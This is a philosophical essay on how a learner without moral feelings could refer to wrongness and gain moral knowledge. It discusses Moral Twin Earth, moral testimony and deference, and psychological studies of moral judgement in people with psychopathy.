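The same principle applies to moral concepts. If wrong acts are the ones that people have reason to blame each other for, we make better sense of someone who blames people for what she calls "wrong" by taking her word to refer to wrongness. This is true in both Utilitas and Kantopia, though at least one of these societies is mistaken about what is wrong. It is also true of a slave owner who blames his slaves for running away. On this view, he is talking about wrongness but is badly mistaken about it, which seems right.

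If the learner uses "wrong" only to predict who will be scolded, we should take the word, at least at first, to refer to what her neighbours condemn. That reading makes sense of her behaviour. If the word referred to wrongness, it would be strange that she cared only about her neighbours' opinions. Our interpretation should change if she began to treat the suffering of slaves as a reason for calling slavery wrong, whatever her neighbours said.

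This explanation works only if there are facts about what people have reason to believe and to blame. It does not help someone who doubts that such facts exist, and Williams does not try to prove that moral concepts have a stable reference.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, also starts from moral facts, but his view limits how mistaken a community can be and still refer to the same thing. He holds that a moral word refers to a kind of thing that matters by the standards of the best moral theory, provided that this kind appropriately regulates how people use the word. If we found that something else regulated a community's use of "right", we would have grounds to deny that they use it to say what we do, even if the word guided their actions. The slave town might still refer to wrongness, because it is sensitive to the wrongness of theft and perjury, but a town that got nearly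 everything wrong would not.

Yetter-Chappell and Chappell object that this rules out some disagreements that seem possible. They suggest that a moral concept might instead depend on both its role in guiding action and what guilt, obligation and righteous anger feel like. Two people could then share the concept while disagreeing radically about what it applies to. This would allow the worst slave owner to have the concept but not the learner, who does not know what those feelings are like.

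### Prinz's Vulcans

Prinz argues that feeling is necessary even for reference. He considers Vulcans, named after the aliens in *Star Trek*, who have no feelings, and denies that their moral words could refer to what ours do. His argument, which relies on his view that the concept of wrong consists of sentiments, is as follows.

1. A response-independent property is one that acts have whatever anyone feels about them. If our concept of wrong referred to such a property, something would have to connect our sentiments to it.
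2. The connection would have to be either a description that we associate with our sentiments or a causal relation between the property and them.
3. Neither a description nor a causal relation connects our sentiments to any response-independent property.
4. "Wrong" therefore refers to a response-dependent property, roughly that of causing disapproval in us.
5. Vulcans do not disapprove of anything, so their word cannot refer to this property.

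The last step does not follow. A person who is immune to poison ivy can refer to the property of giving other people a rash. Likewise, a Vulcan can refer to the property of causing disapproval in humans, and can study which acts have it. Prinz could reply that the Vulcan thinks of this property through a description, while we think of it through our feelings. But then her concept would differ from ours and still have the same reference, as the concepts of Hesperus and Phosphorus do. He could instead say that each speaker's word refers to what causes disapproval in that speaker. A Vulcan's word would then refer to nothing, but the slave owner's word and the visitor's would also refer to different things. As a relativist, Prinz might accept this.

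The third premise is also doubtful. People fear dogs, cliffs and thin ice, which have little in common except that they are dangerous, yet danger is plausibly what fear responds to. Anger might respond similarly to harm and unfairness. Prinz can point out that people in different societies get angry at very different acts, and that slave owners are angry with runaways and not with slave traders. This is good evidence that no single property causes all disapproval. But as the beavers show, a signal can be about danger even if most alarms are false, and a sentiment could likewise be about one thing even if its causes vary. As for descriptions, people who cannot say why an act is wrong may still be relying on commonplaces they have never put into words.

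More fundamentally, the second premise leaves out other possible connections. Williams, like Prinz, begins with a concept tied to blame. He can still arrive at a response-independent property because he asks what people have reason to blame each other for, rather than what makes them blame each other.

Prinz's own account also faces a version of Moral Twin Earth. Sean Holland turned the argument against realists who compare moral properties with colours and explain them by people's responses. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that Holland's argument depends on targeting a direct account of this sort. But the account in step 4 seems direct. On this account, people whose sentiments differ from ours are not talking about the same thing as we are when they say "wrong".

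### What the learner might have picked up in the slave town

As a child in the slave town, the learner hears people condemn thieves and perjurers, and hears no complaints about anyone who lends a ladder. From this she could acquire a word for what people here call wrong, a word for what they would call wrong on reflection, or a word for what is wrong. (People judge "on reflection", in this sense, when they know all the relevant facts and have removed every inconsistency from their views.)

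| Act | What they call wrong | What they would call wrong on reflection | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a neighbour's purse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lying in court | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lending a ladder | No | No | No |
| Slavery, if only false beliefs support it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slavery, if the town would defend it even on reflection | No | No | Yes |

All three words apply to the everyday cases, but not all of them apply to slavery. If the townspeople defend slavery only because they believe that slaves are happier with masters, they would condemn it once they learned that this is false. If they would still defend it because they consistently care only about their own families, then even their reflective verdict is mistaken.

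When the learner hears her neighbours call slavery permissible, she can rule out the third word only if she already knows that slavery is wrong. If she does not know this, she may take their verdict as evidence that slavery is not wrong. She therefore cannot learn which word they are using from further verdicts, even verdicts about slavery.

The learner can find out more about what "wrong" refers to from how her neighbours argue and change their minds. When somebody invents a new way of cheating at the market, they argue about whether it is wrong by talking about who loses and who agreed to what. If "wrong" meant "what people here call wrong", a survey would settle every dispute, and nobody could sensibly debate a new kind of act before the town had a verdict on it. When the town changes its curfew, people say that the curfew used to be nine o'clock, not that they were mistaken about it.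 But if the town frees its slaves and people then say that slavery was wrong all along, they are not talking about their own past verdicts.

It is harder for the learner to find out whether the townspeople mean "what we would call wrong on reflection". She could ask whether slavery would be permissible if the town still approved of it after full reflection. If they say no, that counts against this reading, though Dowell would be wary of relying on what speakers say about imaginary cases. A defender of the reading could also reply that the townspeople mean what they would condemn as they actually are, not as they would be if they were different. Better evidence is whether they admit that they could still be mistaken after their own best reflection, as some people do. Metaethicists disagree about whether such a mistake is possible, and Jackson's moral functionalism rules it out, so the learner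 may not be able to settle the question from her neighbours' conversation.

All this evidence concerns her neighbours' word. What her own word refers to depends partly on how she goes on to use it. If the visitor convinces her that slaves suffer just as free people would, she may conclude only that her neighbours would change their minds if they knew. Or she may take back her claim that slavery is not wrong, and refuse to make it again even after learning that her neighbours know about the suffering and are unmoved. In the second case, we have good reason to think that her word refers to the same thing as the visitor's.

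She could also learn all three words and keep their meanings separate. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a visitor to Moral Twin Earth in a similar position, who knows both what is good and what is good in the Twins' sense but still has to decide which kind of knowledge to consult. If somebody offers to sell the learner a slave, she may know that her town permits the purchase and also that it is wrong, but she can't determine which to act on from facts about what the words refer to.

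### Whether people with moral feelings are better placed

A girl with ordinary moral feelings who grew up in the same town learned "wrong" from the same cases. Her parents' anger at thieves taught her to be angry with thieves, but nobody taught her to be angry with slave owners. If she consults her feelings about slavery, she may find none and conclude that slavery isn't wrong. In that case, her feelings depend on the town's verdicts at least as much as the learner's observations do.

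But feelings do not always follow upbringing. If the girl watches a trader take a child from its mother, she may be horrified, as Fred was when he watched *Roots*, although everyone has told her that such sales are permissible. Her horror gives her evidence that did not come from her neighbours' verdicts. The learner can also see the mother's distress and work out that the townspeople would call it cruel to do this to a free woman. But the learner has to think of making that comparison, which someone who is horrified can hardly avoid. Feelings can also mislead, since the same girl may be just as horrified by a marriage between a slave and a free man.

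Moral feelings give a learner no advantage in referring to wrongness if reference depends on commonplaces, causes or other speakers. If it depends on blame, a learner with moral feelings refers to wrongness from the start, so she is mistaken when she says that slavery is not wrong. Another learner, who uses the same sentence only to report that the town does not condemn slavery, says something true.

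## Whether being told that something is wrong gives moral knowledge

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills described Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to notice that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Hills thought that people have strong reasons not to form moral beliefs this way.

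The detached learner is in Eleanor's position on nearly every moral question. When the visitor to the slave town tells her that slavery is wrong, she may believe him, and her word "wrong" may refer to the same thing as his. But if he gives no reasons, she has only his word for it, which leaves open whether she knows that slavery is wrong.

### Taking someone's word for it

Pure moral deference is believing a moral claim only because someone says so, without grasping the reasons for it. It seems odder than trusting people about other things. In *Moral Testimony*, Fletcher (2016) imagines a tourist on his way to a boxing match, whose friend Ruth tells him that the stadium is on 21st Street and that it is wrong to watch boxing. Nobody would think it strange if he headed for 21st Street because she said the stadium was there, but most people would if he went back to his hotel because she said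 that watching boxing was wrong. It would also sound odd for him to tell someone "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me", although he could sensibly give her word as his reason for thinking the stadium is on 21st Street.

In many cases that look like pure deference, the hearer does some of the moral reasoning herself. Eleanor, for example, may already think that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and her friend, who agrees, is an expert on fish. When the friend says that eating fish is wrong, Eleanor can infer that fish feel pain and draw the moral conclusion herself. A pure case has to leave out such clues. In one of Fletcher's examples, someone says that her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can explain. In another, which he takes from Sarah McGrath, a man who knows all the relevant facts about the death penalty thinks it permissible, then changes his mind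 solely because a friend says it is not.

The learner has fewer clues than Eleanor. At first, all her views about what makes acts wrong come from other people, so she cannot infer the reasons for a verdict by assuming that the speaker shares her values. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, calls deference "foundational" when it gives someone a new value, and he considers this kind the most troubling.

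### Whether testimony can pass on moral knowledge

Robert Hopkins distinguished two complaints about moral testimony. One is that it cannot give the hearer moral knowledge. The other is that it can, but there is something wrong with relying on it.

A non-cognitivist might make the first complaint by arguing that moral statements express feelings, so there is no moral knowledge to pass on. But Fletcher points out that few non-cognitivists now deny that there is moral knowledge, and those who accept it will find the complaint hard to defend. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that on all the main theories of testimony, moral testimony works in principle like any other. Some theories require hearers to have independent grounds for trusting a speaker, while others allow them to trust anyone they have no reason to doubt. Eleanor seems to meet both standards,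 since her friend has a good record and has done nothing to arouse suspicion.

Disagreement about eating meat may give Eleanor a reason to doubt what her friend says, but so would disagreement about a question in history. Disagreement also does not explain why moral deference seems odd. Howell observes that almost everyone thinks it wrong to torture people for fun, yet taking that on trust seems, if anything, worse than deferring about a controversial matter.

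People also cannot learn from testimony what they do not understand. If the learner still takes "wrong" to mean "what people here call wrong", she will think the visitor has said something plainly false about her town, and she will not learn from him that slavery is wrong.

### Knowing that an act is wrong without knowing why

Most critics of moral deference make the second complaint. According to Hills, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Suppose that the reason is the suffering of farm animals. If Eleanor understood this, she would be able, in the right circumstances, to do six things:

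- follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude from the animals' suffering that eating meat is wrong
- draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as buying eggs from caged hens
- give the right reason when someone tells her only that eating meat is wrong
- give the right reason when someone tells her only the verdict on the similar case

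Hills thought that people need moral understanding to have a good character and to do the right thing for the right reasons. McGrath gave the example of a child who refrains from lying because he knows that lying is wrong, but has no idea why. In her view, he is not acting on the reasons not to lie.

Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, replies that moral testimony can itself give people moral reasons to act. He describes a spy in a villain's laboratory who finds a message from a reliable informant, who writes that a red button in the next room will be hard to push but that morally the spy must push it. The spy manages to push it and saves the day. Wodak thinks the spy deserves praise, and had more moral reason to push the button than if the message had left out the part about morality. McGrath can agree that the spy deserves praise, since she allowed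 that people who act on testimony may deserve it and still fall short of an ideal.

People can also learn reasons from testimony. Howell notes that we all began by deferring to our elders, and that a child's isolated moral beliefs become more secure as she learns why they are true, even if other people teach her the reasons. If he is right, whether Eleanor can connect the claim that eating meat is wrong with anything else she believes matters more than whether somebody told her it. None of Hills's six abilities is explicitly an ability to feel. A detached learner who kept asking "Why?" could perhaps acquire them for many acts.

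### Belief without the character that goes with it

Howell doubts that understanding is all that people lack when they defer. He imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions reliably. One of its users, Urkel, has studied moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so no case ever strikes him as wrong. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and whether he should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. Once he has the answers, he can explain and justify everything that follows from them. Ursula, by contrast, is bad at giving reasons and cannot follow sophisticated explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell thinks Urkel is seriously deficient despite his understanding, and that Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks.

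After years of asking questions, the detached learner might become much like Urkel. Howell argues that a virtue unites beliefs, feelings and inclinations to act. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to, and is glad when she has. The app can supply the belief, but it is unlikely to supply the feelings or the inclinations.

This also explains a case in which a person defers to his former self. If a man with amnesia discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange for him to adopt that view on that basis, even if he trusted his former self's honesty and judgment. Howell thinks this is because the old belief is no longer connected with anything he now feels or accepts.

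Howell criticizes the person who defers, but he agrees that she may know what the app tells her. He also thinks that people who would find it very hard or impossible to find out what is right on their own should almost always defer. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that if someone who acts on moral advice falls short of an ideal, this may be because she was already ignorant, and the advice may have improved matters.

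In *Against Moral Deference*, Covaci (2019) objects to repeated deference rather than to single cases. Each time people defer, they miss a chance to practise deliberating about what to do, and so they fail to develop that capacity. The learner could partly avoid this by working out her own answer to each new case before asking her neighbours.

### Feelings that testimony seldom produces

Fletcher accepts that understanding matters but doubts that its absence explains why pure moral deference is so rare. For that explanation to work, people would have to avoid deferring because they wanted to develop their moral understanding, and he finds it implausible that enough people care about that. He also finds that deference can seem odd outside morality. It is strange to say "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me." A runner can ask her doctor how to become healthier, but it would be odd for her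 to accept on the doctor's word alone that she would be better off giving up athletic success for slightly better health. It is not odd, however, to learn from Ruth that the Spanish word "soñoliento" means sleepy.

Fletcher's explanation is that judgments about morality, beauty and one's own good are closely connected with feelings, and that testimony alone does not easily produce those feelings. He gives three reasons why this is so for anger, blame, guilt and resentment:

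1. People have these feelings in response to particular features of an act or person. Someone who hears only that a cousin did something immoral does not know whether to feel disgust at cruelty or resentment at cheating.
2. The feelings seem to be deserved. A man who has never felt any anger about executions has taken this to be the right response to them, and his friend has given him no new fact that would make anger seem right.
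3. People have less rational control over their feelings than over their beliefs. Guilt can persist after we decide that we did nothing wrong, just as food can go on disgusting us after an expert has assured us that it is delicious.

Whether testimony can produce a moral judgment depends on what a moral judgment is. If it is a feeling, as some non-cognitivists hold, then pure deference can hardly ever produce one. If it is a combination of a belief and a feeling, testimony can easily produce the belief but not the feeling. Fletcher also considers a realist view on which the judgment that an act is wrong is a belief that resentment would be fitting. Testimony can produce this belief, and it may even be knowledge, but the hearer will probably not feel the resentment she believes is fitting. Similarly, someone who hears only that Colin is admirable may come to know that he is, but will not admire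 him.

The explanation fits a wide range of cases. For example, it correctly predicts that taking someone's word for what is sexy, disgusting or shameful will seem odd. But philosophers who, like Brink, see no such connection between moral judgments and feelings cannot use it. The realist version also gives very little reason to doubt that testimony is a source of knowledge. And the mismatch between belief and feeling can arise without testimony. Fletcher himself mentions a person who reasons her way to the belief that eating meat is wrong but still cannot blame people who do it.

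### Disapproving on someone's word

Hearers may have good reason to disapprove of an act just because of what someone tells them, even if they seldom do. Wodak argues for this by comparing two cases. Wei and Xiao are both highly reliable, and equally so. Wei tells you about seeing someone do something wrong, while Xiao tells you only about seeing someone do something. You disapprove of the act in both cases, but you seem to have less reason to in Xiao's. The only difference is the word "wrong", so Wei's use of it must have given you some reason to disapprove.

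Wodak then varies how reliable the speaker is. You have less reason to disapprove than Wei gave you if Ying, who is only fairly reliable, says the same thing, and more if the extremely reliable Zhao calls the act evil and monstrous. Wodak concludes that testimony can justify disapproval just as seeing the act could, since people who witness wrongdoing seldom study it carefully before they disapprove.

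One objection is that the method would also justify laughing at jokes we have not heard. Banzai laughs because a friend tells him that Scar said something funny, while Ed laughs because a friend tells him that Scar said something. Wodak replies that the method relies on our intuitions about such pairs, and that Ed does not seem to have less reason to laugh than Banzai, because neither has any. His opponents can say that disapproval is like laughter in this respect. But disapproval does seem different. A mother who hears from a trustworthy teacher that another child did something terrible to her son has reason to be angry before she hears the details. (She will probably be imagining injuries, though, and Fletcher would say that she has added to the testimony.)

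Wodak concludes that Fletcher's explanation is incomplete. If testimony gives people a good reason to disapprove, we need to know why it is odd for them to disapprove in response. Fletcher could answer that people often cannot feel what they have good reason to feel. A nervous passenger may be just as frightened of flying after reading statistics that give him an excellent reason not to be. The two philosophers are also discussing somewhat different feelings, since Wodak chose approval and disapproval partly because they require less knowledge of their objects than blame does. They could both be right if people have reason to disapprove of what Wei saw but rarely feel much about it until they learn what it was.

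### Ordinary advice and the risk of doing wrong

Sliwa defends moral testimony by pointing out how ordinary it is. People who are unsure what they ought to do often ask a friend whose judgment they trust, and we think this is sensible. Philip Nickel meant to make deference look bad with his example of a man who asks his mother whether to lend rent money to a friend addicted to heroin, but many readers will think the man did well to ask. Fletcher explains that the man can guess his mother's reasons. She probably thinks the loan would help his friend avoid a crisis that might make him face his addiction. People can guess the reasons behind much ordinary advice, so such advice supports pure deference less than Sliwa hopes.

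David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that people ought to defer to someone more likely to make the right moral decision, because relying on their own judgment carries a greater risk of doing wrong. If a hospital manager makes the right moral decision 60 per cent of the time and her colleague would do so 80 per cent of the time, then relying on her own judgment in a hundred cases will lead to about 40 wrong decisions instead of about 20, and patients will suffer from the additional mistakes. Enoch agrees that deferring can seem odd and, like Fletcher, attributes the oddness to missing emotional responses.

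The argument is convincing when the manager knows that her colleague has better judgment. It also applies to the learner, whether or not she cares about the risk, because the people she might wrong have an interest in her judging correctly. But the learner first has to find out whose judgment is better.

### Choosing whom to trust

If the learner asks three people whether an act is wrong, and each is right 80 per cent of the time independently of the others, all three will be right 51.2 per cent of the time and exactly two will be right 38.4 per cent of the time, so the majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. By following the majority rather than one person, she can reduce her errors from one in five to about one in ten.

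But she has no independent way to check the figure of 80 per cent. She can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, whereas to check a moral adviser's answers she would already have to know which were right, and then she would not need the adviser. McGrath (2009) developed this argument in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, and Michael Cholbi (2007) calls the difficulty the credentials problem. The learner cannot solve it by noting how often her three advisers agree, because advisers who are right 80 per cent of the time will be unanimous in 52 per cent of cases, and so will advisers who are right only 20 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, so she would do better to ask only one of them.

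Her neighbours also share an upbringing, so their judgements are not independent. The whole town may be mistaken about slavery, and if one neighbour is wrong about it, the others probably are too.

Howell thinks the credentials problem is no worse in morality than elsewhere, for three reasons. People can test an adviser on questions they can already answer and then trust her on others. They can rely on what others say about her, as they do with scientists whose work they cannot assess. And they do not always need to establish that a speaker is reliable, since they take directions from strangers. These are good replies on Eleanor's behalf, but they help the learner less. At first, the learner cannot answer any moral questions for herself, so she has no way to test an adviser. If she asks who in town has good judgment, she will hear from people with the same upbringing. It may be reasonable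 to trust a stranger about slavery when nobody contradicts him, but here the visitor and the town contradict each other.

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, offers a way to check advisers without already knowing any moral truths. We first sort the psychological processes by which people form beliefs into types whose reliability we can predict statistically. We then measure how reliable each type is, perhaps by counting how often it produces true beliefs about non-moral matters or how often it produces beliefs that contradict one another. Finally, we adjust our confidence in moral claims according to the reliability of the processes that lead people to believe them.

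The learner can find reason to discount some moral opinions without feeling anything. She might notice, for instance, that some of her neighbours believe whatever suits them, while others listen to both sides. When they argue about whose cow broke a fence or how much grain a field will yield, she can find out who was right. If the first group is right in 55 per cent of these cases and the second in 85 per cent, she has reason to discount the slave owners' opinion of slavery, provided they hold it because it suits them.

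The weakest step in the argument is the inference from people's reliability about cows to their reliability about slavery. A process that works for one subject may not work for another, and someone who thinks we need a special sensitivity to detect wrongness will deny that skill in settling arguments about fences is evidence of it. The test for contradictions avoids this problem because the learner can apply it directly to moral beliefs. If she asks a hundred people the same moral question in two different wordings and 30 contradict themselves, at least 30 of the 200 answers are false, so at most 85 per cent are true. The actual figure could be lower, since people can be consistently wrong. Sinhababu's method is therefore likely to be better for identifying unreliable people than reliable ones.

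### Experiments on attitudes to moral testimony

Philosophers usually begin from the claim that moral deference seems worse than other kinds, and psychologists can test whether other people share this impression. According to Brick's *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (2024), James Andow (2020) found that people were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience, but they made no such distinction for descriptive beliefs. He also found some evidence that people thought relying on moral testimony was less legitimate because they expected more disagreement and deception about morality.

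Brick tested a different explanation, proposed by Andreas Mogensen, that people who defer about morality seem not to be true to themselves. She first told 451 people about Eleanor, who in one version believed her friend and in the other reached the same conclusion by thinking the matter through. On a scale from 1 to 5, their feelings about Eleanor averaged 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she did not. Their agreement that she was "being true to herself" averaged 2.50 and 3.82, respectively.

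For a second study, Brick recruited 901 people and added a version in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat well and her friend recommends a searing pan. This time the scales ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| What Eleanor does | Feelings about her | "Being true to herself" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks through whether eating meat is wrong | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Believes her friend that it is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
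| Looks into how to cook meat | 4.94 | 5.60 |
| Believes her friend about the pan | 4.94 | 4.85 |

Deferring made people feel less positive about Eleanor only when the question was moral. Brick's statistical analysis linked about 70 per cent of this drop to lower ratings of how true she was to herself, but it cannot show that those ratings caused the drop.

The results support a mild form of the philosophers' impression. In both studies, people's feelings about Eleanor were close to neutral when she deferred about meat. In the moral story, she asks her friend "rather than thinking further", but the cooking story has no such phrase, so people may have been reacting partly to her laziness. Becoming a vegetarian on somebody's word is also a bigger step than buying a pan. Brick did not ask participants whether Eleanor knew that eating meat was wrong.

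### When the hearer has no moral feelings

Several of these complaints have less force when the hearer is the detached learner. She cannot be untrue to her moral self, because at first she has none. Fletcher's explanation gives her no reason to prefer argument to testimony. Even if she believes that resentment of slave owners is fitting, she will not feel it, whether the belief came from the visitor or from her own reasoning. If moral judgments are feelings, neither testimony nor argument can give her a moral judgment. Howell says that a sociopath should often defer to others, and that even psychopaths could gain justified moral beliefs from Google Morals. He would still think that they lacked something, but using the app would not have caused the lack.

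Hills's complaint still applies. A learner who has memorised a thousand moral verdicts is worse off than one who has asked for the reasons behind them, even if neither has any moral feeling. The second can judge acts that nobody has mentioned to her and notice when her neighbours' reasons do not support their verdicts.

But every chain of reasons ends somewhere. After Eleanor has asked why eating meat is wrong, and then why the suffering of animals matters, it may simply seem to her that suffering is bad. At that point Urkel has only the app's answer. Howell admits that Urkel is no worse at justifying his basic judgments than other people, since they cannot justify theirs either. But Urkel may be worse at resisting a mistake. If the app began to label unnecessary pain acceptable, Eleanor would suspect a fault in it. Urkel could object that the new answer conflicted with earlier ones, but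 if those changed too, he would have no grounds to object.

The learner is in less danger than Urkel if she has several sources, because they are unlikely to all change their minds at once. She may also stop relying on them. Howell counts someone as deferring only as long as another person's opinion sustains her belief. Suppose the visitor writes years later to say that he was wrong and that the suffering of slaves does not matter. If the learner gives up her view of slavery when she reads the letter, she was still deferring to him. If she writes back to ask what he has learned about slaves that could make their suffering matter less, his word is no longer her only reason for believing that slavery is wrong.

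## Evidence from people with psychopathy, brain injury or autism

No real person exactly fits the description of the detached learner, but psychologists have asked people with weak or damaged feelings which acts are wrong and compared their answers with other people's. People diagnosed with psychopathy tend to feel little guilt or concern for others, often from childhood. People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is injured in adulthood first learned moral words with ordinary feelings and then lost some of those feelings. Autistic people have moral feelings, but philosophers discuss them because many find it hard to tell what someone else is feeling.

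### The moral/conventional task

Psychologists test the moral/conventional distinction by asking people about rules in an imaginary school. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, describe a version that the psychologist James Blair had used with adults and children. Four stories are about moral wrongs. A child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano or takes somebody's bag. Four are about breaches of convention. A boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story the researcher asks:

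- Is it OK to do this?
- How bad was it, on a scale from 1 to 10?
- Why is it bad?
- If the teacher said that anybody could do it, would it be OK?

According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three reliably say that a teacher's permission would make it acceptable to talk in class, but not to hit someone.

The detached learner could pass this test by giving the answers her neighbours would give, so passing doesn't show that someone makes moral judgments of her own. Failing is more informative, because it suggests that the person hasn't even learned the pattern in other people's judgments.

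### Blair's finding and how Prinz reads it

Many animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission, and Blair proposed that humans have a similar mechanism, which makes another person's distress unpleasant to see and holds back violence. On his account, a child who hits somebody and sees the tears gradually comes to find the thought of hitting unpleasant, but talking in class doesn't make anyone cry. He therefore expected that people with psychopathy, if they lack this mechanism, would see no important difference between acts like hitting and acts like talking in class.

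In a study published in 1995, Blair gave the task to 20 men in British secure hospitals, ten with psychopathy and ten without. Only the men without psychopathy made the usual distinction.

Blair found that men with psychopathy rated moral wrongs normally but were unusually severe about breaches of convention, as Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues explain in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*. The men tended to say, for example, that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. But Prinz, who thinks that moral judgments consist of emotions, cites Blair's work as evidence of the opposite, that people with psychopathy treat moral wrongs as if they were only conventional.

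Prinz could reply that people who fail to draw a distinction haven't grasped it, whichever way they err, just as someone who calls every four-legged animal a dog has not learned the word "dog". This is fair, but the direction of the error matters for his claim about what these men mean by "wrong". If they meant only "forbidden by whoever is in charge", they should have said that hitting is fine when the teacher allows it, and mostly they did not.

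Blair suggested that the men wanted to show the staff that they had learned the rules, since they hoped to be released. If so, their harsh judgments about skirts and chatter are evidence of caution and tell us little about their concept of wrong. That motive does not easily explain why the men with psychopathy were less likely to mention harm to the victim when Blair asked what made an act bad. A man trying to make a good impression would surely have mentioned the victim if he had thought of it.

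### When condemning everything gains nothing

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task so that anyone who called every act a moral wrong would be right only half the time. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort 16 acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, and told them how many acts belonged in each group. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although IQ did.

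This is good evidence that people with psychopathy can learn which acts others regard as moral wrongs. But the later study got this result by asking prisoners to reproduce a classification that other people had made, whereas prisoners in Blair's study had to say whether an act would be OK. The later study therefore supports the claim that someone with weak moral feelings can learn which acts the word "wrong" applies to, at least when the acts are familiar, but it cannot show that he judges anything wrong.

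Research on younger offenders does not show Blair's pattern either. Dolan and Fullam gave his stories to 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England. When the school's normal rules applied, the 45 boys with the highest psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the others did. They were also more lenient about both kinds than the 39 lowest scorers, whereas Blair's adults had been more severe. When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers distinguished less well than the 31 boys in the middle group. Dolan and Fullam do not report the same difference between the high scorers and the lowest scorers, although it should have been clearest there if psychopathic traits were responsible.

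The scoring helps explain why such results are confusing. Each answer that an act is not OK scores one point, and a person's distinction score depends on how many more points they give the moral stories than the conventional ones. Someone who forbids all eight acts gives four points to each kind of story, and someone who permits all eight gives none to either. Both have a difference of zero, so two people with opposite attitudes can appear to have the same deficit.

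### Dilemmas about harming one person to save several

Other researchers have used dilemmas that no rule learned at school would settle. In one, somebody can save five people from a runaway train by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Researchers call this a personal harm because it involves direct physical contact. In an impersonal version, somebody can save the five by pulling a switch that sends the train towards one other person. Most people are more willing to pull the switch than to push the stranger.

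Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men who had committed no offence. After an earlier stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol had risen in both comparison groups but not significantly in the men with psychopathy. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that these judgments do not require normal emotional processing, and that people with psychopathy know what is wrong but don't care.

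The experiment gives that conclusion less support than the title suggests. The question after each dilemma was "Would you X?", and a man might truthfully say that he would do something he thinks wrong. To check that the men were not lying, the researchers also asked questions such as how important it is not to steal. The men with psychopathy scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the men who had committed no offence, again not a significant difference. This does not rule out lying, because anyone who wants to look good knows how to answer a question about stealing.

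The samples were also small, with 14 men in one group and 23 in the other. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly a full standard deviation. It is also unclear how many of the 14 met the study's own standard for psychopathy. Cima and colleagues required a score of at least 26 out of 40 on the usual checklist, and report that the group averaged about 27 with a standard deviation of 8.6. If all the scores were between 26 and 40 and averaged 27, the standard deviation could not be that large, so either the 8.6 is a misprint or some of the men scored below the cutoff.

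Koenigs and colleagues did find differences. They tested 24 prisoners in Wisconsin with checklist scores of 30 or more and 24 with scores of 20 or less. They divided the high scorers by anxiety because some researchers think psychopathy comes from an inborn lack of emotion in people with little anxiety but has other causes in anxious people. The table gives the average share of proposed actions that each group accepted.

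| Group | Personal harms | Killing one person to save several | Impersonal harms and broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without psychopathy (24) | 46% | 61% | 59% |
| Psychopathy, low anxiety (12) | 58% | 74% | 73% |
| Psychopathy, high anxiety (12) | 49% | 63% | 79% |

The killings in the middle column are a subset of the personal harms. The low-anxiety group accepted significantly more personal harms than the men without psychopathy, while the high-anxiety group did not. With only 12 men, however, the true difference between the low-anxiety group and the men without psychopathy could be anything from a tenth of a standard deviation to one and a half. The two groups with psychopathy did not differ significantly on the killings either. They did differ significantly when the researchers compared only the eight least anxious men with the eight most anxious, but that test seems to treat the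 16 men's 160 answers as if each came from a different person.

It is also not obvious that accepting more killings shows a poorer grasp of morality. Most of the answers in every group favoured killing one person to save several, and Moore and Rashdall, who thought we should always do as much good as possible, might have agreed. The last column is more troubling, because it includes acts such as lying about one's income to pay less tax. But Koenigs and colleagues also asked "Would you?" rather than whether the act was wrong.

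*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* suggests that results depend on whether people are asked what is acceptable or what they would do. In the study, 102 students answered both questions. Those with more psychopathic traits, particularly traits involving a lack of emotion, more often said that they would harm one person for the greater good, but they were no more likely to call doing so acceptable. This could explain Koenigs and colleagues' findings, since their prisoners may have differed from one another in what they would do and not in what they thought right. However, students with somewhat high scores are not prisoners with a diagnosis, and the study does not explain why Cima and colleagues found no difference in choices.

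### How large the differences are

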